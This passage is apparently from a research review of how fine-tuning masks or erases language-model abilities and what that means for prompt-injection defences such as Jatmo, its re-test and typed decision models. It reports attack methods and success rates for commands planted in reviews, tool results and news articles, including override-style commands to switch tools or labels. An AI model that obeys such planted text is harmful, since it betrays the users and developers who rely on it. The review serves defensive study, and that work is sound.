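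θ = Σ (average output of head j), over those ten heads.

On a test of common-sense questions, adding the vector for the corresponding instruction to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 24% to 68%. Removing it from a model that was doing well lowered accuracy from 52% to 0%. Fine-tuning changed the vectors only slightly, and adding one back restored the tuned model's ability to follow the corresponding instruction. Jiang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly covers old skills with new patterns rather than erasing them.

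The result is good evidence that the rest of the network can still carry out the task once something indicates which task to do. It is weaker evidence about whether the network can still follow instructions, because the vector comes from prompts with correct examples and so supplies information that the instruction alone did not convey. For multiple-choice questions, that information may be little more than the answer format.

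A follow-up by Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, is closer to the case of classifiers. They tuned four chat models on sequences of tasks, some made up entirely of classification. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average score on four general tests changed as follows:

| Model | After classification tasks | After writing tasks |
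|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −19.6 | −9.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | −4.9 | −12.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | −8.6 | −16.3 |
| Mistral-7B | −5.9 | −12.7 |

In three of the four models, learning to return labels did less damage than learning to write, so classifiers do not forget more as a general rule. Some losses also reversed during training. Llama-2-7B's score on an object-counting test fell to 67% of its original value after the second task, then rose to 122% two tasks later. This rebound would be hard to explain if the second task had erased the skill.

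### A thin wrapper over the old ability

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studies small models whose abilities can be defined exactly. In the paper, a model has a capability f if, for every input x in some domain, a linear readout of one of its layers gives f(x). Fine-tuning may leave f in place and add a wrapper g, so the model outputs g(f(x)).

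They trained a small transformer to count letters in strings from an artificial grammar. A marker at the start of each string showed which letter to count. Then they tuned the model to count only the letter b. In some of the tuning sets, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could keep counting a's and add one, in which case the wrapper would be g(n) = n + 1.

The tuned models behaved as if they had learned this. If b had been rare in pretraining, tuning on such strings soon made the model fail at counting a's. After tuning with a small learning rate (the size of each weight update), removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and impaired its ability to count b's. A probe could also still read the number of a's from the tuned model's activations.

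Retraining gave further evidence that fine-tuning can mask an ability without erasing it. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning to count b's, models that had often counted b's in pretraining relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining took about 3,000 steps. The control, which had never learned to count a's, took 4,500 steps and succeeded only with the larger of two learning rates. The old ability clearly survived in the first group, but the second group's lead over the control was modest.

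Whether fine-tuning only added a wrapper also depended on the learning rate. At the larger rate, a tenth of the average rate in pretraining, probes recovered the old count less well from some models. In a second set of models, with hand-built weights, the attention heads stopped attending to the letter "a" only when fine-tuning used the larger rate and the strings contained no shortcut. An earlier mechanism seems most likely to survive fine-tuning if the new task can use it.

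A further experiment is closer to instruction following. Jain and colleagues pretrained models on simple English stories written to instructions, such as a request for a plot twist, and tuned them to stop writing twists. One method brought the share of stories with a twist down to 12%, the same as in a control pretrained without twists. They then trained both to write twists again:

| Steps of retraining | Tuned model | Control |
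|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models looked identical before retraining, but the tuned one learned faster, so it had kept something that wasn't visible in its stories. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so this test can distinguish the models only early in retraining. The individual figures are rough, because nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth and so probably come from 16 stories each.

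### Facts that return without being taught again

If a model is retrained on one set of facts and tested on another, the retraining can't have supplied the answers. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people and tuned it to answer questions about them, then tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

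At each stage they retrained a copy on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy was nearly 100% throughout those first 150 steps and still 96% at the end. The retraining data didn't contain the tested facts, so the weights must have kept them. The model had lost the ability to recall them when asked. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematics, where a skill that seemed lost came back after training on format alone.

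Palit and colleagues explain how so many facts can disappear at once. In their simplified model, the internal vectors for different facts share a common part of strength α. While the model is learning new facts, the vector h of every old fact moves according to

dh/dt = −α × (average error signal from the new facts).

If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the errors point the same way and all the old vectors shift together. This shift hides the old facts by favouring the new answers, but it barely changes the differences between the old vectors. Once the model has learned the new facts, a normalisation step that keeps the vectors at a fixed length makes the shift counterproductive, and training reverses it. In transformers trained on invented biographies, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered without further training on those facts. In a pretrained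 language model, Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update.

A classifier that generates its labels as text seems to be an extreme case of concentrated answers, because every training example ends in one of a few words. If the same mechanism applies, much of what such a classifier appears to forget is only hidden. However, Palit and colleagues tested recall of facts, not classification or instruction following.

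After the recovery, recall declined again, slowly and permanently. Small changes specific to each fact had accumulated, and reversing the shared shift could not undo them.

### Longer training and full-weight training

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured when hidden abilities start to disappear. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had, for example, six interchangeable forms, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three. The models soon almost stopped producing the other three forms. But they still represented a dropped form almost the same way as its equivalents and, when it appeared in the context, could use it to predict what came next. The models lost this understanding only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

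Luo and colleagues trace the difference to two kinds of movement in the weights. Their training algorithm, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. When the changes all point the same way, t steps move a weight by about ηt. When they fluctuate at random they mostly cancel, and the weight moves by only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a fixed distance is therefore

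- proportional to 1/η if the data keeps pushing in one direction, as it does when the model learns to stop producing certain forms
- proportional to 1/η² if random noise causes the movement, as it seems to when old representations decay.

Tuning at three learning rates gave results that fit both relations. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppressing a behaviour would thus take 10 times as many steps, while the representations behind it would last 100 times as many. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the decay of these representations. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero, could make them decay sooner.

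They repeated the test with a small model pretrained on English and French and tuned on English alone. By step 100, it no longer wrote French well, and its representations of French degraded only after that. When they put French back into the training data early, the model recovered it immediately, but when they did so later, it relearned French much less well. Two Qwen coding models showed this gap between losing the output and losing the representations only in limited cases, so it is unknown how many steps would erase an ability in a large model. Yoon and colleagues' classifier wrote mostly word fragments after eleven passes over its data, and its earlier abilities could have been either masked or erased by then.

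Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, describe a case in which tuning erases an ability directly. They analyse a single simplified attention layer that learns linear regression in context. Its prompt contains pairs of an input x and an output y = θ·x + noise, and it has to predict y for a new x. One matrix compares the new input with the examples, and another, the value matrix, determines what the layer does with the result. After pretraining on many different rules θ, the layer can infer a new rule from its examples. Lee and colleagues then tune it to predict outputs for one particular rule without examples. For five-dimensional inputs, a noise variance of 0.1 and a rule of length 1, their formulas give these average squared errors, where 0.1 is the best possible:

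| Training | Trained rule, no examples | Any rule of length 1, unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Tuning all the weights | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Tuning the value matrix only | 0.32 | 0.11 |

When every weight can change, the best solution stores the trained rule in the value matrix and zeroes the weights that compare inputs, so no prompt can bring back the ability that depended on them. The layer loses this ability because comparing inputs interferes with the new task, as the higher error of 0.32 in the last row shows. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, by contrast, nothing in the new data conflicted with the old representations, which only drifted.

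A single layer trained to its optimum is very different from a language model tuned for a few hundred steps, but Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on humanities questions without examples. Full tuning improved the model's answers when the prompt contained no examples but worsened them when it contained seven. Tuning only the value matrices avoided most of this decline.

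These results limit what the instruction-vector experiments can show, because those experiments used LoRA, and deleting LoRA's matrices restores the original model exactly. Full-weight training can't be undone this way, and it can change the parts of the model that LoRA leaves unchanged. *HyperRepair* (2026) cites evidence that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so newer models might lose more of their earlier abilities than the older models used in most of these experiments.

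### What trained classifiers inherit

Reward models give a more direct view of how much of a language model survives in a classifier. A reward model reads a request and a response and returns a single score. Developers train it on pairs of responses of which people preferred one, using

p(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

and then use its scores to train chatbots. Like a classifier with a head, it returns a number where the original model returned words.

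*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and Llama-based models to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, so the difference existed before any tuning.

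Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using identical data and settings to rule out differences in training data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two.

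The experiments used LoRA, so full-weight training might have removed more. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences also showed a large gap, but those researchers had kept the word-predicting layer and added a loss term to preserve the models' ability to write.

Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, found that a model tuned for security work classifies scripts with a circuit already present in the general Llama model he compared it with.

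A preference for certain words is much simpler than following an instruction, so it could survive training that destroys instruction following. Still, the reward models show that replacing a model's word output with a score, and training it on tens of thousands of examples, need not remove what it learned earlier. How much instruction following remains may depend on whether the new task uses it. A classifier that always answers the same question doesn't need to read instructions, but a decision model does because its question comes with the text.

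## Jatmo: a base model trained for one task, and a later re-test

A model that always performs the same task doesn't need to read instructions. *Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) bases a defence against embedded instructions on this idea. Piet and colleagues hold that instruction following is not latent and that a language model gains it only through instruction tuning. Since a base model "cannot understand instructions", they reason, a version tuned on a single task won't understand them either, and should treat a planted command as ordinary text. They wrote this before Hewitt and colleagues found that narrow tuning can bring out general instruction following.

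### A model that never receives the instruction

An application normally sends a language model a single string, P + D, where P is the developer's instruction and D is the data, such as a set of product reviews. Because both arrive in the same way, the model may act on a command in D. Database programmers face a similar problem and solve it by sending the query and the user's input separately. Jatmo does something comparable in three steps:

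1. The developer collects ordinary inputs D₁, D₂ and so on for one task.
2. An instruction-tuned teacher model M writes an output for each input, Rᵢ = M(P + Dᵢ). The teacher could obey a planted command, but these inputs don't contain any.
3. The developer fine-tunes a base model on the pairs (Dᵢ, Rᵢ), leaving out the instruction P.

The application then gives the finished model only the data. The main drawback is that every task needs its own model. A developer without any inputs can have GPT-4 generate them. When GPT-4 had one real example to imitate, models trained on the generated inputs reached about 96% of the teacher's quality.

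Piet and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher and davinci-002 as the base model, with up to 400 training examples for each of seven tasks. For the last two tasks in the table below and for sentiment, they measured quality by accuracy on the datasets' original labels. For the others, GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the outputs from 0 to 100. The success rates are for commands at the start, at a random point in the middle, and at the end of the input:

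| Task | Jatmo's quality compared with GPT-3.5 | Success against GPT-3.5 (start / middle / end) | Success against Jatmo (start / middle / end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising code | 2% lower | 98 / 12 / 96% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 2% lower | 100 / 89 / 99% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| Summarising product reviews | Same | 98 / 93 / 100% | 0 / 0 / 2% |
| Translating English to French | 1% lower | 100 / 52 / 100% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
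| Summarising news | Same | 99 / 71 / 100% | 1 / 0 / 0% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Same | 89 / 84 / 85% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| Rating the similarity of two sentences | 1% lower | 99 / – / 100% | 0 / – / 0% |

On average, planted commands succeeded 87% of the time against GPT-3.5 and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. Each figure is for the most effective of 13 planted texts, so the GPT-3.5 figure is close to a worst case.

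The quality results fit the idea that base models have latent abilities. Summarising product reviews worked with only 10 training examples, far too few to teach a model to summarise, so the base model must already have been able to do it. This does not show that instruction following was also latent.

### What the zeros leave open

The low success rates are weaker evidence about the base model than they seem, because Piet and colleagues chose ten of the 13 planted texts for how well they worked on GPT-3.5. Other texts might have worked better on a tuned davinci-002.

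They also counted a success only if the output was exactly the requested words. This probably hid few successes, at least for news summaries, where they read the outputs and found only four partial successes in 3,900 attempts. In two of these, the model wrote the requested word and then summarised the article.

The criterion is a more serious problem for the classification tasks. The planted texts contained commands to write words that aren't among the task's labels, and a model trained to write only labels is very unlikely to produce them. A planted text that changed the answer from "negative" to "positive" would have counted as a failed attack. The zeros for sentiment, toxicity and similarity therefore don't rule out that a command can change a classifier's label.

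The comparison also changes two things at once, and either could explain the protection. GPT-3.5 was instruction-tuned and received the task as a prompt, while the Jatmo models started from a base model and learned the task through fine-tuning. Separating the two effects would require testing a base model without the single-task tuning and GPT-3.5 with it.

Piet and colleagues found that their translation model was unstable at a temperature of 1 and gave good results only at lower temperatures. They suspected that the base model's default behaviour of continuing text had survived the tuning, and that the model was switching between this and its new task.

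### The re-test

Suri and McCrae tested Jatmo again in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (December 2025), using stronger attacks than the original tests had. The task was to summarise three reviews of beauty products. GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries for 1,500 training pairs, which contained no instructions. They tuned three base models with LoRA, and also tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same data.

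Of the planted prompts, 72 told the model to add a certain word at the end of its output, and another 72 asked it for the current date. The counts below follow from the published percentages. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the reference summary, from 0 to 1:

| Tuned model | Added the word | Gave a date | Overall success rate | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 10 of 72 | 4 of 72 | 9.7% | 0.29 |
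| Llama-2-7B | 12 of 72 | 4 of 72 | 11.1% | 0.33 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 19 of 72 | 17 of 72 | 25.0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 72 of 72 | 72 of 72 | 100% | 0.88 |

The GPT-3.5 result is one of the comparisons missing from the original study. Piet and colleagues had correctly predicted that their method would not protect a model that was already instruction-tuned. After training on 1,500 examples of only summaries, GPT-3.5 still carried out every planted command. Single-task tuning had not erased its ability to follow instructions, and had done little to hide it.

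The base models did much better, so starting from a base model probably helps. But they also had far fewer weights than GPT-3.5 is thought to have, and Suri and McCrae tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service instead of with their own LoRA setup. These differences could explain some of the gap.

Suri and McCrae conclude that base models retain a tendency to obey commands, and suggest that it comes from tutorials, wikiHow and Stack Overflow in the pretraining text. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation.

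### How much the re-test shows

The success rates are imprecise because there were only 144 attempts per model. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 6 to 16% for the small Qwen model, 7 to 17% for Llama-2 and 19 to 33% for the larger Qwen model. The true uncertainty is greater because many of the prompts were variants of each other. The larger Qwen model still seems easier to redirect than the other two, which differ by only two successes.

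Suri and McCrae also did not count false positives, meaning outputs that their program would have marked as successes even if the input had contained no command. The program looked for the added word at the end of the output, or for a date or a phrase about the current date anywhere in it. A summary could mention a date because one of the reviews did. The added word is too unusual to appear by chance, but it was already in the planted text, and a weak summariser might copy the end of its input. The same text with the word but no command would have been a useful control.

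Most importantly, the re-test leaves out the untuned base models, so we can't tell whether single-task tuning made the models more or less likely to obey commands. If the untuned Qwen1.5-4B had obeyed 60% of the commands, tuning would have cut that rate by more than half. If it had obeyed 5%, tuning would have raised the rate, much as narrow tuning brought out instruction following in Llama-2 and OLMo.

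The larger Qwen model is also the least documented. It appears in the results, but the descriptions of the training and attack setup list only the other two base models. The pretraining data for Qwen models, including this one, may also have contained instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, since the smaller Qwen model had the lowest success rate.

Stronger attacks can't explain all of the higher rates either, because the re-test used different base models and a looser definition of success. A model can also add a word to a finished summary while still doing its trained task, whereas the original commands required it to abandon that task. Even so, the re-test is good evidence against complete immunity. For each of the three base models, at least 10 of 72 outputs ended with a word that doesn't belong in a summary of beauty products. Copying might explain some of these, but probably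 not all.

### Are better summarisers easier to redirect?

Suri and McCrae also argue that quality trades off against security, because the models with higher ROUGE-L scores obeyed more planted commands. The two rankings match exactly in their table, but the evidence is weak. GPT-3.5 is the only instruction-tuned model, which is enough to explain how often it obeyed the commands. Of the other three models, the lower two are practically tied, so the trend depends on the larger Qwen model alone. Three models ranked at random would also fall in this order one time in six.

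ROUGE-L is also a doubtful measure of quality here. GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries, so the score partly measures similarity to GPT-3.5's writing, which favours a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Suri and McCrae also computed the scores under attack, so the scores reflect both the ability to summarise and the effect of the planted text.

A larger study of translation suggests the opposite. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, gave translation systems questions to translate, along with a planted request to answer them instead. With the simplest version of the request, a judge model classified 46% of the outputs from general-purpose language models as answers, compared with 26% for language models tuned for translation. Without the request, it classified 6% as answers in both groups. The tuned models also answered less often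 than the general-purpose ones with each of the other four versions of the request.

Across all the systems, better translators were slightly harder to redirect. For every additional 10 points of BLEU on clean text, the rate of successful redirection fell by about 1.6 percentage points, but translation quality explained only 14% of the variation. The trend is weak, and many of the systems were not tuned from base models. Still, the result makes it unlikely that better task performance generally increases vulnerability.

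There is older evidence that more capable models are sometimes easier to redirect when they haven't been tuned for a single task. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, asked mostly untuned models to repeat sentences and ignore any instructions in them. The models improved with size up to a point and then got worse. Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, found that the largest GPT-3 was easier to redirect than medium-sized versions when translating from English into German or French. Larger Llama-2 base models were also easier to redirect when translating into English, but one worked example in the prompt removed that trend. Indicating the task clearly therefore seems to matter at least as much as model size, and single-task tuning indicates the task much more strongly than one example does.

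### What untuned base models do with planted commands

Newer studies provide the comparison that both Jatmo and its re-test lack, though on other tasks. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions on commands planted in text:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% | 69.0% |
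| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% | 90.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% | 57.1% |

These figures support Jatmo's advice to start from a base model, since every base model obeyed less often. But the largest one obeyed half the commands, which contradicts the claim that base models can't follow instructions. The low rates may also understate the problem, because a command in the researchers' document test succeeds only if the model writes a working tool call, which base models are often poor at. All the percentages are multiples of 1/42, so each probably comes from just 42 cases.

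Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) found in *Hidden in the Comments* that starting from a base model gave almost no protection. They gave models unfinished programs containing comments that asked for insecure code. On average, 86.5% of the completions by four base models contained a security weakness, compared with 84.5% for six instruction-tuned models. On ordinary coding tasks, the rate was at most 5.1% for any model.

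The base models may not have treated the comments as instructions. In ordinary programs, a comment usually describes the code that follows it, so code that matches the comment is the likely continuation. A base model can therefore carry out a planted command by predicting text, without understanding instructions, and the result is the same for someone using the model.

In the test by Wen and colleagues, the base model obeyed commands more often than its tuned version, but the commands were the user's own message. Whether a base model is safer therefore depends on the model and on where the command appears. Jatmo's base model, davinci-002, may also have been a favourable case, since it reportedly predates chatbot text in OpenAI's training data.

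### An instruction alone and an instruction inside task data

Hewitt and colleagues' narrowly tuned models answered many kinds of requests, while Jatmo's models almost never carried out a planted command. Both groups are base models tuned on one task, but they were tested on very different inputs. Hewitt and colleagues gave their models only an instruction, which usually looked nothing like the training data. The commands in Jatmo's test were planted inside inputs that otherwise looked just like the training data.

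The hypothesis that a model infers its task from the prompt explains how this could produce opposite results. Suppose a model has been tuned to summarise reviews and can either do that or answer a request. The odds that it summarises are

odds after tuning × evidence from the reviews × evidence from the request.

With invented numbers, and treating the pieces of evidence as independent:

| Input | Odds after tuning | Evidence from reviews | Evidence from request | Odds of summarising |
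|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1,000 | 1 | 1/100,000 | 1 to 100 |
| Same request among reviews | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1/100,000 | 10,000 to 1 |
| Stronger request among reviews | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1/10,000,000,000 | 1 to 10 |

When the input contains only the request, nothing in it indicates the trained task, so the model answers. Surrounding the request with reviews like those it was trained on makes the model far more likely to summarise, although a strong enough planted text can still override their effect.

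Several findings fit this account. Hewitt and colleagues' mathematics-tuned model kept its trained notation mainly on inputs that resembled the training problems. In Jatmo's review task, the planted text that succeeded was considerably longer than the rest of the input, so most of what the model read was not reviews. Some of Suri and McCrae's models wrote irrelevant code instead of the summary, which suggests that the planted text made another kind of output more likely without getting the model to follow its instructions.

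The account doesn't fit every result. Tuned GPT-3.5 obeyed all the commands while its summaries still closely matched the references, so it evidently could do both tasks. A model can also treat a command as an addition to its task.

Another difference in the training data may have helped Jatmo. In most of Hewitt and colleagues' narrow datasets, the input was a request and the right output fulfilled it, whereas Jatmo's inputs were data. Some must have contained commands by accident. For example, a customer may tell other shoppers not to buy a product, or a character in a novel may order someone to leave the room. The right output summarises or translates such a sentence, which gives the model some practice in treating commands as data.

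Neither Piet and colleagues nor Suri and McCrae report giving their tuned models a plain request with no reviews or articles around it. If the models answered it, that would show that the ability had survived the tuning and that the familiar input had kept it hidden. Adding reviews around the request a few at a time would then show how much familiar text is needed to restore the trained behaviour.

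## Decision models: language models turned into classifiers

Each of Jatmo's models does a single job, so it never receives an instruction. A decision model, by contrast, gets a new question with every request. The calling program sends a text, a question and a list of answer options, and the model returns a probability for each option without generating any text.

The company TypeSafe started a wave of such models when it released Jev on 15 September 2026. TypeSafe charges about 4 cents per million input tokens and reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. By 12 November, a leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed 300 models. Programs use decision models to route support tickets, choose an agent's next action, judge another model's output or label data for research. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 papers on the subject that appeared between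 19 and 24 September. It found improvements in speed and cost, but no sign that the new interface is more accurate than reading label probabilities from a comparable language model.

### One request, one pass

Allahyar and colleagues explain their model GLiDE with a request about a damaged parcel. The customer has attached two photos, and the program asks whether to refund, replace, escalate or ask for more information. GLiDE answers in four steps:

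1. The program writes the customer's message, the question and the options into one prompt. It gives each option a one-token code, from A to D, and ends the prompt with "Answer: (", so that a code is the natural next token.
2. The network turns the prompt into one vector per token. Only the last vector, h, matters for the answer.
3. A matrix W with 255 rows, one for each possible code, turns h into scores, z = Wh. The program keeps the four scores for A to D and discards the rest.
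4. A softmax over the remaining scores gives the probabilities, pₖ = e^zₖ / Σ e^zⱼ.

For example, scores of 3.0, 1.9, 1.25 and 0.25 would give 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalation and 0.04 for asking for more information.

W is a classification head, but its rows start as copies of the rows for the same codes in the language model's output layer. Before training, GLiDE therefore gives option A the same score that the language model gave the token "A".

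An ordinary language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so it reads the customer's message before it knows the question. Allahyar and colleagues removed this restriction from 16 of the 64 layers. The model can now read the message in light of the question and compare the options with each other, but it can no longer write text. They then trained it to minimise

−0.3 log p(correct option) + 0.7 KL(q ‖ p),

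where p is GLiDE's distribution over the options, q comes from one or more teacher models, and KL measures how far p is from q. One teacher reasons in writing before it answers. GLiDE never sees the reasoning, only the probabilities the teacher reached.

GLiDE's training used more than 1.6 million questions from over 500 kinds of task. Because the question kept changing, training encouraged GLiDE to keep using it, which most single-task fine-tuning doesn't do.

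### What the developers start from

Few decision models start from a base model. The table lists the systems that matter here:

| Decision model | Starting model | Already instruction-tuned? |
|---|---|---|
| GLiDE (27B) | Qwen3.8-27B | Yes |
| Jeff 1.1 | Four Gemma 4 and Qwen models | Yes |
| SemIf-4B | Qwen3.5-4B, with no further training | Yes |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Qwen3.5-9B | Apparently |
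| Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | No |
| Laya and VON | ModernBERT | No |
| Open-Jev | DeBERTa-v3-large | No |
| Jev | Not disclosed | Unknown |

Allahyar and colleagues call Qwen3.8-27B their "base" model, but other developers use it unchanged as a teacher that reasons before answering, so it had clearly had further training after pretraining. ModernBERT and DeBERTa are encoders, networks that read a whole text at once and don't generate text. TypeSafe describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM" and has not published its architecture or training data.

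An instruction-tuned model needs little or no training to become a decision model. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B lettered options and read the probabilities of the letters, without any training. On their 2,352 test questions, Gemma scored 79.6 and Jev scored 80.1 on a measure that combines accuracy with how well the probabilities match the results. Training LoRA matrices and a correction to the head raised Gemma's score to 89.0, and this tuned version is the largest of the Jeff models. Training the head alone helped little or not at all.

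The tuned model could thus already decide between stated options. It is less clear whether base models can too. Tang and Zheng report that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-0.6B-Base's F1 by about eight points, but the model still scored below larger models that had received no decision training.

The Jeff models' decision training masks the original model's abilities without erasing them. When a Jeff model isn't confident, the program can switch off the matrices that this training added, let the original model write up to 512 tokens of reasoning, and switch the matrices back on for the decision. GLiDE can't switch back to its original model this way because its last training stage changed every weight.

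### Do they answer the question they receive?

Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, compared four Jeff models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Their main aim was to find the sentences that support a decision, but they also counted wrong decisions on 3,279 questions from seven datasets. The questions covered clinical trials, contracts, government guidance and other subjects. Each prompt told the model to apply the given criterion to the given document and choose one option. One dataset, FinQA, asks for figures that the model has to calculate from financial reports, and it accounts for most of the difference:

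| Starting model | Errors before decision training | Errors after | FinQA errors before | FinQA errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 293 | 201 | 81 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 578 | 278 | 312 | 36 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 456 | 190 | 234 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 722 | 352 | 363 | 84 |

These models still used the question after decision training. The right answer depends on the question, and the largest Jeff model was right 94% of the time. But the improvement is weak evidence about instruction following. Between 73% and 92% of it comes from FinQA, where the models had to do arithmetic without writing anything down. They had learned from a teacher that could write out its reasoning. On the other six datasets together, errors fell by only 9 to 25%. The Jeff models were also trained on dozens of public datasets, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with this kind of question.

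These questions also never require a model to do anything unusual. A model gives the same answer to an ordinary question about a contract whether it applies the stated criterion or relies on what such questions usually mean. A better test uses questions for which these two approaches give different answers.

### When a name contradicts its definition

A program can give each option a short name and a definition. In one task from *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026), "yes" means that a person should inspect an agent's work and "no" means that nobody needs to. The researchers swapped the two definitions and changed nothing else. A model that follows the definitions should now answer "no" when an inspection is necessary. If it still answers "yes", it has in effect decided that no inspection is needed.

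They did this with 1,200 questions about invoices, agents, security alerts and customer service, and with 1,800 for Open-Jev. As a control, they also swapped the definitions of options with neutral names. The shares of decisions that changed were:

| Option names | Laya | Jev | Open-Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 76.9% | 32.5% | 19.5% |
| 0 / 1 | 6.5% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| A / B | 6.0% | 1.7% | 26.0% |

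Laya's accuracy with "yes" and "no" fell from 87% to 28% after the swap, well below guessing, and Jev's fell from 71% to 52%. These figures give both answers equal weight. Open-Jev is hard to judge because it was only about 60% accurate before the swap and also changed many answers when the names were A and B. Laya and Jev can both use the definitions when the names are neutral, but a familiar name often overrides the definition the program supplies.

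This failure isn't specific to classifiers. For *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) wrote support-ticket questions in which only the definitions contain the rule to apply. Their main version of Laya got 74.2% right when the options were named "escalate" and "hold", and 89.3% when they were named A and B. Two ordinary language models also did better with A and B. Qwen2.5-7B went from 78.9% to 90.9% and Mistral-7B from 72.3% to 87.7%. The researchers read these two models' answers from the probabilities of the option names. No request in this comparison contains a contradiction, so a confusing task can't explain the errors.

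Renaming the options affected Laya because one expression in its code writes each option into the prompt as a name followed by its definition. VON's code writes only the definition. Azizi and colleagues tested this without changing either model's weights. When they removed the names from Laya's prompts, renaming the options no longer had any effect. When they added names that contradicted the definitions to VON's prompts, its accuracy on three standard classification tasks fell from 85.1% to 22.8%. Gao and Gao had found something similar in base models, where a label's ordinary meaning had nearly as much influence as the examples in the prompt.

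Two further tests show more directly how weakly these small models respond to instructions. Azizi and colleagues added a sentence to Laya's instructions saying that the options' names were arbitrary and their definitions decided the answer. This raised accuracy by 1.4 points, whereas renaming the options raised it by 15.1 points. They also reversed yes/no questions by starting them with "Is it false that". The models' answers hardly changed, so Laya's accuracy fell from 64% to 36% and VON's from 74% to 26%. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary language model, fell from 69% to 28%.

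A model can therefore return sensible decisions on varied questions while missing a word that reverses the question. It responds to the subject and usual form of the question without carrying out the instruction. But Laya and VON are encoders with fewer than half a billion weights, and larger decision models may do better. Geuter and colleagues' training data includes questions from a generator that also makes negated pairs, which should help the Jeff models.

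### Planted text in two experiments

*Decision Hijacking* tested Jev on 510 cases in which an agent has just received a tool result containing a planted request to use a different tool. Jev had to choose between finishing the user's task, using the first tool again and using the other tool. It chose the other tool in 9 cases (1.8%). The planted request raised that tool's probability by 0.043 on average.

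*Decision Hijacking* then added an explicit command to override earlier instructions. Jev never chose the planter's tool in this condition, and the tool's probability rose by only 0.009. In a repeat of the comparison, the probability was 0.034 lower with the command than without it (95% interval 0.015 to 0.062). If Jev were simply obeying commands, a more forceful command should have worked at least as well.

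The 1.8% doesn't show that Jev is safer than a general language model, because the study tested no other model on these cases. The planter's tool also had nothing to do with the user's request, so the model was unlikely to choose it however it handled the planted text.

*Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* does compare different systems on the same inputs. Its researchers asked three general models and two decision models to sort news articles into four topics. They added a plain note that stated a wrong topic as a fact, or a stronger note that also made a demand about the answer. In the larger of two runs, with about 385 articles per system, the hijack rates were:

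| System | Kind | Plain note | Stronger note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | General | 65% | 100% |
| Kimi-K3 | General | 31% | 100% |
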